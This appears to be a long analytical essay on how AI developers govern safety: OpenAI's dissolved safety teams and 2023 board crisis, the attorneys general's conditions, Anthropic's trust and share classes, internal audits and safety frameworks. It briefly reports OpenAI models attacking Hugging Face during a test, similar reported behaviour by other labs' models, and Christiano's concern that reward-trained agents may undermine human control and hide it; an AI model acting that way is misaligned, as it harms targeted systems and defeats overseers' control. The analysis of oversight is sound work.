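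In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over biological risk, cyber risk and other subjects, and Scandinaro had moved to studying AI that improves itself. OpenAI called the change "streamlining", according to Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026). CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman on "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

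OpenAI rejects the *Financial Times*' description. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement. The spokesperson said the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to Jain, "our head of safety". As of 18 August, the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

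The Next Web and OpenAI both describe separate leads responsible for separate dangers, so their accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. They differ on whether those leads still make up a team and, more importantly, on whom they answer to. The Next Web places them inside the teams that ship the product, while OpenAI places them under Jain. If the July arrangement still held in August, Jain reported to Glaese, who is responsible for research as well as safety. It remains unclear who sets the leads' pay and who combines their findings when a model poses two dangers at once.

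### Why the teams ended when they did

In all four cases, counting Preparedness as the *Financial Times* does, the team broke up when its leader left or changed jobs. This suggests the teams depended on their leaders' standing with the executives. A company replaces the head of a team it can't operate without, but OpenAI could release models without Superalignment or AGI Readiness, and it didn't replace their leaders when they left.

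But OpenAI reorganises its other teams too. Its staff grew from about 770 to about 1,700 in the year after November 2023. The Next Web cites a count of twelve executives who left in 2026, and notes that the company also shut down Sora, its video app. Any small team might be short-lived in such a company. To show that safety teams fare worse, we would have to compare them with research and product teams of similar size, and nobody seems to have published the figures. General upheaval explains the end of Mission Alignment reasonably well, but it is a poor explanation for Superalignment, because people familiar with that team say named executives repeatedly refused its requests while it still existed.

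### Other developers

An earlier dispute over safety at OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic. According to the *New Yorker* passages that thezvi quotes, Dario Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands while OpenAI was negotiating a deal with Microsoft. The top demand concerned a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a rival that got close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Altman agreed, but Amodei then found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Amodei, his sister Daniela and other colleagues left in 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021.

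Anthropic's founders control its budget, and they had quarrelled with OpenAI over safety, so a safety researcher there is less likely to need a patron like Sutskever. Leike joined the company after leaving OpenAI. But Anthropic's safety staff depend on the founders just as Leike depended on Altman, and the founders could change their minds about how much risk to accept. The founders' priorities haven't kept the company out of trouble either, since CTech mentions reports that models from Anthropic and Meta behaved much like those in the Hugging Face attack.

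Google DeepMind has councils of senior staff as well as research teams. In 2025 it described two councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research and projects against Google's AI principles, and the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems. A council can continue after losing a member, and a co-founder who leads one has the kind of standing that Superalignment lost when Sutskever left. However, a council that reviews other people's work is more like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group than like a team with its own researchers and chips. Good evidence on how often either council has stopped anything is hard to find.

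Meta chose integration early, in November 2023, when it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products. Former employees of xAI, Elon Musk's company, told reporters in early 2026 that its safety organisation was effectively dead. They left unhappy and may not be neutral, but if they are right, xAI had little safety work left to integrate into its product teams.

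### Separate teams or integrated staff

OpenAI's leaders have defended integration in similar terms since 2024. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* describes the first reorganization, when the company said it was moving the Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them isolated. He also thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. The Next Web makes a fuller case for integration, arguing that warnings sent to a central team can end up being filed away, and that the people writing the assessments are not those closest to the models.

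Defenders of separate teams reply that someone should look for dangers full-time, across all subjects, without having a stake in the product launch. Outsiders are also more likely to notice when a company closes a named team, since it can reassign one biologist in a product group without anyone outside hearing of it. The end of Superalignment made headlines around the world.

Both sides seem to be right, but about different problems. In the first section's example, a model turns out, two weeks before release, to be of real help in making a biological weapon. A biology specialist working alongside the engineers might have seen early signs months before and asked them to remove some of the training data while that was still easy. A separate team might have seen the model only when it was nearly finished. But if the danger appears only in the last two weeks, the integrated specialist must ask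 the manager who decides on her promotion to miss a launch date, while the separate team can object without that worry. Integration therefore probably works better for problems that show up early and are easy to fix, and separation for those that show up late and are hard to fix. With catastrophic risks, a company most needs someone to object in the late, hard cases.

A company can combine the two by placing specialists in the engineering teams while a head of safety outside those teams decides on their pay and promotion. The specialists would also need the right to take a disagreement directly to the advisory group or to the board's safety committee. OpenAI's statement about Jain is compatible with this design, but a reporting line alone doesn't show that the company uses it.

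The history so far is not enough to decide between the two. Superalignment was a separate team and did badly, but it was a research group with no formal say over launches. Its failure shows that executives can deprive a separate team of resources, but it is little evidence of whether they would overrule one. In August 2026, after the reported break-up of Preparedness, OpenAI slowed work on a model because of its cyber capabilities, so someone there could still call for restraint. But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and The Next Web rightly declines to draw a conclusion from the order of events.

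If a company has really integrated its safety staff into development, they should be getting more and earlier changes made to training data, safeguards and test plans. Counting blocked launches isn't enough to show this, because a lack of late objections could mean that engineers fix problems early or that safety staff have given up objecting. If late objections fall and early changes don't rise, the company has weakened its safety work.

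Time and computing power also need checking. Twenty specialists who move to product teams and spend half their hours on ordinary product faults do the safety work of ten, even though the headcount is the same. OpenAI would need to compare the hours and computing power used for dangerous-capability tests and safeguards before and after July 2026, using one definition throughout. The Superalignment pledge was hard to check because it lacked such a definition.

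The most telling evidence would be a dispute in which a specialist wanted to delay a launch by several weeks, the people responsible for the launch did not, and someone had to choose. One such case in which the launch was delayed would be better evidence of integration than any organisation chart. Several in which it wasn't, or a run of alarming test results after which no specialist objected, would suggest weakening. OpenAI could publish a log of these disputes, with the date, the objection, the decision and the decision-maker's name, without revealing anything about how its models work.

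## Can boards and trusts hold out against investors and staff?

A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, a legal power that OpenAI's safety teams never had. A company's founding documents can also let a charity or a trust choose the directors. Legally, these bodies have the final say over management. But the company also needs money, chips and researchers. Investors and suppliers can withhold the first two, and researchers can leave. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to protect control of dangerous technology from ordinary commercial pressure, but they secured different rights at different times.

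### DeepMind asks its owner for independence

DeepMind's founders bargained from the weakest position because they had already sold the company. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 and could then choose its directors, set its budget and refuse any change to its constitution. Google had promised the founders an ethics board as part of the sale, but the public never learned who sat on it or what it decided.

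DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy. They reasoned that no single corporation should control very powerful AI, and one idea was a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. Google refused, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff in April 2021 that the effort was over. The *Journal* revealed the end of the talks the next month.

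DeepMind had little leverage over Google. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent group wrote off roughly £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. The founders could have quit and taken researchers with them, but Google would have kept the chips and the existing work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. That probably gave him more influence over Google's AI than before, but Google can take that influence away.

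### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's directors already had the independence that DeepMind's founders wanted. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the company OpenAI used to raise money, and they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote on the board.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) recounts that they said he was "not consistently candid" with them and thought this threatened OpenAI's mission. WilmerHale, a law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. But Altman was chief executive again five days after his dismissal, following a campaign that TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s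 Mistakes* attributes to Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff.

Microsoft had leverage because OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Within three days of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft said it would hire him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new research group, and it offered jobs to colleagues who wanted to join them. OpenAI's employees could now quit without giving up their pay or their projects. If they had left, Microsoft would have had the researchers, the chips and the licence, and the directors would have controlled a company with hardly any employees.

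The planned share sale gave employees a financial reason to take Altman's side. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees of a private company rarely get such a chance to sell their shares, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. If an employee planned to sell $2 million of shares, and thought the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead with Altman and a 20% chance without him, the dismissal reduced her expected proceeds by $1.4 million. Many employees also admired Altman or thought the directors incompetent, so it is hard to say how much of their anger was about money.

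More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Each new signature made it safer to sign and more awkward to refuse. Nobody knows how many employees would have left, and the directors could find out only by risking the company. If the employees had carried out their threat, they would have continued the same research at Microsoft without a nonprofit overseeing them.

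The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They gave staff and investors no concrete example of what Altman had concealed, so people who might have supported them had no evidence to rely on. A better-prepared board might have held out longer. WilmerHale found that the dismissal arose from a breakdown of trust and not from worries about product safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a board could stop one dangerous release, which would hurt staff and investors much less than losing Altman did.

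Altman's return was a defeat for the board, but it was also a settlement. Three of the four directors who had voted against him, including Sutskever, lost their seats. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, and Altman did not regain his own seat until March 2024. Caputo's impression is that the directors who joined afterwards worry less about catastrophic harm than those they replaced.

### What two attorneys general obtained

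OpenAI next proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It could not easily do this without the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, as OpenAI is. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit "all of humanity", so its beneficiaries are everyone. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state.

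According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, the company changed its plan. Under the new plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation still controlled by the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025 Jennings issued a formal statement of no objection, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

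Both officials made their consent conditional. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. When those directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, also requires the foundation's written approval before the company can take certain actions, including changing its mission, selling a material part of its assets and, with an exception for one existing class of stock, creating new shares that vote on directors.

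The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the foundation's board, gained most from the agreement. It can order safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum requires a contract between the company and the foundation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive.

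In the earlier example of a model that could help make a biological weapon, the committee could therefore stop the launch even after OpenAI's executives had approved it. It would have to hear about the problem first, though. Kolter is entitled to the information the company's directors receive, but if safety staff and executives disagree, the directors may hear only the executives' version.

The attorneys general can act if the foundation starts to give its powers away. The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the foundation's expense. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

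Notice is weaker than a veto, however, because an attorney general who dislikes a proposal still has to persuade a judge. For a material change to the committee's authority, the memorandum requires only "advance notice", with no minimum period. It also lets the foundation's directors give up the shares that carry control, and several of the conditions last only as long as the foundation holds those shares. So a lot depends on the directors, and most of them are allowed to sit on the company's board as well. Delaware asked for only two directors, including Kolter, who are not on the company's board.

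Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The November 2023 dismissal counts about equally for and against his point, because the nonprofit acted but lost. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise letters against the restructuring, was slightly more positive. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that he saw two "silver linings" in the deal, the rule that directors consider only the mission and the committee's power to halt releases. It is still unknown whether the committee would use that power against determined executives. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but there is no public sign that the committee ordered it.

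### Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the Italian article *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped pioneer training models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and served under two administrations as a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the US government's model-testing body.

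In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he accepted because he sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and thinks neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. His argument has two parts. First, AI may soon do all the work of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this could be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Better algorithms would then produce more and better automated researchers, which would improve the algorithms again. Second, developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical.

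Christiano puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and warns that these numbers are only his beliefs. Together they imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years. He joined OpenAI because he thinks it could reduce the danger considerably if it "rises to the occasion" by strengthening safeguards, slowing development where necessary and sharing evidence. He says that by joining he neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

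A committee that oversees safety tests needs someone who can read the results without relying on management's summary. Few people can do this, which is one reason the same names recur. Christiano is among the best qualified, and in December 2023 TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* listed him as a member of Anthropic's trust.

Christiano's appointment also came seven weeks before a Delaware deadline. The state had given OpenAI a year to have two foundation directors who were not on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano appear to meet that condition. California requires at least one "current" foundation director, in addition to the chair, to serve only on the foundation's board. If "current" means in office in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count. Neither state's conditions prevent the other directors from removing a committee member who causes trouble.

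### OpenAI prepares to sell shares to the public

OpenAI added two financiers to its board in July 2026, ahead of a stock-market listing that could come as early as the end of the year, according to Asianet Newsable. They are David Vélez, who runs the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of Bank of New York Mellon, who will chair the audit committee.

A listing by itself would leave the foundation's legal rights intact, since the company would still need the foundation's written approval to change them. But it would change the pressures on the people who exercise them. Once OpenAI has a share price, directors who delay a model will see within minutes how investors react, and so will every employee who owns stock. A listing would also ease other pressures. Shareholders could sell their shares to someone else but could not ask the company for their money back,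 and employees who could sell on any trading day would depend less on a single planned sale like the one the 2023 dismissal endangered.

Outsiders might also learn more about disputes. US rules require a listed company to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about how it is run. The rule would discourage OpenAI from quietly forcing out a dissenting company director. It would probably not help Kolter or Christiano, because they are directors of the foundation, which would not be the listed company.

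### Anthropic's trust and its special share

Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, chose a different design. Its board answers to shareholders like an ordinary company's, but a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects some of the directors. After OpenAI's 2023 crisis, anxious investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reports that he told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic had consulted about the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could.

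Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary investors | General shareholder matters, one vote a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
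| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes, including the election of directors outside the trust's control | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of the "Class T" directors, who make up a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The trust elected one of five directors in late 2023. By October 2026 it was entitled to elect four of seven, but one of its four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The trust had chosen Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Shareholders had chosen the other three directors, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's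 president. The chief executive had the casting vote if the board split three to three, so while the seat was vacant, the trust's directors could not outvote the people they were supposed to check.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) says that the trust elects four of the seven directors now that Anthropic is listed. But according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors freely, and the founders' 50.1% decides the election of three more. The trust also nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Daniela Amodei will sit on this committee under an exemption from Nasdaq's usual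 independence rules.

Suppose the trustees conclude that Dario Amodei is about to release something dangerous and want to remove him. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't dismiss him themselves because they act only through the directors they elect. They can replace any of their three directors who refuses to vote against him, but they need a fourth vote, which has to come from someone the founders found acceptable. If the seventh director sides with Amodei, the trustees need the committee's permission to replace that director, and Amodei's sister is on the committee.

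This probably makes a sudden dismissal like Altman's less likely, which is the reassurance clients wanted in 2023. It also gives Anthropic's executives less reason to fear the trust.

### Who can change the trust, and who sits on it

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of its shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Critics worried that big investors such as Amazon and Google might form one. According to loops, the company's certificate of incorporation gives shareholders no such override, so the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

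After the listing, the danger to the trust's power seems to come from inside the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's staff have by law some of the leverage that OpenAI's staff had to create with a letter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast their 50.1% of the vote, so four people can settle any general shareholder vote.

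The trust has five members and is led by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health. Anthropic announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, the head of a national-security think tank, in 2025, and of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, in January 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and these backgrounds support his view. Trustees can hire technical advisers, but they must first recognise that a question needs one. The two members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee also come from other fields, Narasimhan from pharmaceuticals and Liddell from government.

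The trust should become stronger when the founders leave. According to KSL, once most of them have gone and their special share no longer exists, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election at a time. That would make it hard for an outsider to take over the board quickly. But few people expect the founders to leave soon, and the years that matter may come before they do.

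### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after a record $81.3 billion offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dario Amodei promised that day that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure". Mowshowitz, however, interprets the company's filing to mean that Anthropic will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

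The new shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust, so the listing put little formal pressure on Anthropic. Its spending commitments are a bigger problem. The Tech Portal reports that at the end of September the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Of those commitments, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months. With about $79 billion from the offering, the company has roughly three times that amount, so it can afford to hold back a model for a few months. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, because even with the offering, the total commitments are more than four times its cash, and only continued growth can pay for them.

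Suppliers may also turn out to have more influence than those with votes. Six companies that make chips or provide computing power (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26 billion of stock privately alongside the offering. Microsoft put pressure on OpenAI's board in 2023 without needing a vote.

Employees' interests changed as well. Those who aren't founders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day, but most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the co-founders up to a year. Until then, a dispute between the trust and management that lowered the share price would cost staff money on shares they could not yet sell. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Head Topics that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. It would cost staff the most during those first months.

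### Protection from removal and an audit of decisions

Caputo argues that companies should borrow ideas from independent agencies in the US government, such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause, so no president can quickly replace the board with loyalists. The Fed also pays its costs from interest on securities it owns, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for a budget.

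When Caputo wrote, OpenAI's chief executive still appointed the Safety Advisory Group. If the Preparedness team reported a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board therefore depended on people the chief executive had chosen for its information. Caputo proposes having the board ratify appointments, protecting members of both the team and the group from removal, and setting aside money for their work, independent of the company's growth. Of these measures, the set-aside money would have helped the Superalignment team most, if it had covered chips as well as salaries.

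Caputo admits that this would slow a company down, and that US courts have turned against independent agencies because such agencies obstruct the president. But those rulings concern presidential power and don't prevent a private company from limiting its own chief executive's power. I worry more that a panel nobody can remove may be wrong or idle for years. Fixed terms of three or four years would reduce that risk and still outlast most disputes over a launch.

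An internal audit function would give the board information it lacks. Internal auditors are staff who check whether a company's controls work and report directly to the board. Banks and listed companies have had them for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the models, of the surrounding systems (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance, meaning who decides, who can override them and how warnings reach senior leaders. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, cause the most delay and go out of date fastest.

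A governance audit at OpenAI might compare what the safety staff recommended, what the Safety and Security Committee heard, and what the executives did for each of the last ten major releases. That comparison could expose decoupling. It would be less useful for judging whether the safety tests can find the danger, so Gomez and colleagues favour combining the levels of audit.

Audits are difficult to schedule and staff. Major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could report a fault after three more models had been released with it. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest auditing different things at different intervals. Outside auditors are more independent, but each additional person with access to a model's inner workings increases the risk of a leak. One compromise is for an internal chief auditor to bring in external specialists and give them only the access each task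 requires.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for checking that risk management is adequate, but a company could comply without creating an audit department. It also matters which board the auditors report to. At OpenAI, the audit committee under Vince belongs to the company, while the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. The audit committee is the natural choice for financial controls, but the Safety and Security Committee seems better for release decisions, because its chair can't also be one of the company directors whose conduct he may have to examine.

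### A power base outside the chief executive's reach

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School doubts that any of these arrangements can last. As Caputo summarises his argument, no internal safety body will survive unless the company's basic structure contains a power that can counterbalance the chief executive. Protection from removal works only if the board enforces it, and auditors can only inform the directors they report to. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors were the counterweight to Altman, and most of those who had opposed him were off the board within days.

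The best reply to this objection is that Altman can't appoint or dismiss the attorneys general, and OpenAI can't end its agreement with California without the state's consent. If the company tried to abolish the foundation's right to choose directors, the attorney general would learn of it three weeks in advance and could go to court. The attorneys general have this power because the founders chose to set up a charity in 2015, long before they knew what the charity would be worth, and not because OpenAI volunteered it.

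But the conditions protect the structure more than any particular decision. If the committee decides in good faith to release a dangerous model, an attorney general has little basis to object. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor may care less about AI or more about the company's jobs in the state. Neither official could have saved the board in 2023, because a court can stop OpenAI from rewriting its charter but can't make 700 people come to work. The staff's threat to leave was strong because Microsoft, which had no nonprofit to answer to, was ready to hire them. It would have been weaker if every serious employer had faced similar limits.

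Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has supervised its trust in this way. The closest thing it has to an outside enforcer is a shareholder lawsuit. Delaware lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit. In a private company they need at least 2% of the shares, but in a listed one, stock worth $2 million is enough. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares, whereas 2% of the company would have cost about $22 billion. The listing therefore allowed far more people to sue. They would find it hard to win, since courts accept almost any balance that informed directors without a conflict of interest might reasonably strike. They would also have to pay lawyers to seek a decision that could reduce the value of their own shares.

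## Do companies keep the safety commitments they write for themselves?

A committee or trust that wants to stop a release needs a standard to judge the model by, and at a frontier developer that standard is usually the company's own safety framework. Companies have kept some of the promises in these frameworks, including a few that cost them money. But Anthropic withdrew the most expensive promise, to stop developing a model until its safeguards are adequate, before ever having to keep it.

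### How a threshold works

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes an ideal if-then commitment, based on practice in older hazardous industries. The company first states how much harm it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then picks a test result that signals the risk is above that limit, and a level of protection that would bring it back under.

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold is a useful example because a model has crossed it. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model has a "Critical" capability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the framework as requiring safeguards during the development of such a model, even if the company has no plans to release it.

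Suppose engineers give a half-trained model some hacking tools and a set of well-defended practice networks, and it breaks into most of them unaided. If OpenAI decides that this counts as Critical, work on the model must stop until it meets a stricter security standard, with isolated machines, restricted network access and closer monitoring. The rule can therefore delay the company's research months before any launch.

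Someone still has to decide whether the result counts, because "many" doesn't specify a number and practice networks may be easier to break into than real ones. OpenAI was cautious when the question arose over its model Astra in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out a Critical capability and, before it had finished testing, paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements. In September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had given a model that designation.

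### From one policy to twelve

METR, which also evaluates models for OpenAI, proposed the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind soon after. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later.

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. They came from the first three companies and from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. This means 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework, as they had promised. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI were among the signatories that had not. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. California, New York and the EU now require some developers to publish a framework, so publishing one is no longer much evidence that a company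 would do so voluntarily.

The frameworks agree most on the commitments that burden companies least. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and explain how the company may update the document. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and only eight state conditions for halting development. One of those eight was a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

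### Scoring the documents

The group SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted categories: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it addressed in an exemplary way. Firm language ("we will") scored higher than discretionary language ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed every score.

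| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The median score is 18%. The scores are so low partly because they measure AI companies against aviation, which has had decades to develop its practices. It may be fairer to compare them with what AI companies have already put in writing. A company that copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median.

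The gap between the typical company and this composite one is largest in governance, which covers board oversight and audit. The median company scored 20% there, and the composite scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Banks worked out how to organise an audit department long ago, so immature science doesn't excuse these low scores.

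Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving them a measurable definition. Nearly all scored zero on looking for kinds of danger that nobody had already listed.

A company's score for its written framework is weak evidence of how it behaves, because it may do more than it publishes, or less. xAI had one of the better scores for describing how a catastrophe might unfold, but it released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework. A draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 with cyber abilities above the draft's limits, and the final framework, published the next month, left the thresholds out. Outsiders can't rule out that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had passed them, though the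 order of events doesn't prove it.

Companies also earn points for making a promise, even a bad one. A company could set its danger threshold so high that no model would reach it before doing harm, and still score well for having a threshold. The highest overall score went to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### Small lapses and small edits

Anthropic has published some of its own failures, which are better evidence of conduct than any score. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that one round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. More worryingly, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing before it answers, and a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic (2026) lists these lapses on its policy page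 and says they posed minimal risk. The company improved its tracking of such lapses and extended the deadline to six months.

The policy did change what Anthropic built. It grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, the third of which, ASL-3, was meant for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. To meet that standard, the company developed classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025. That month it also amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change was small compared with what the company built, but it weakened the standard just as the company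 had to meet it.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the February 2026 revision the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

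The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises for itself is widest at the threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's own insiders, up to and including the chief executive, could not either. For itself, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, and public reports reviewed by an outsider, but says it cannot guarantee the rest alone.

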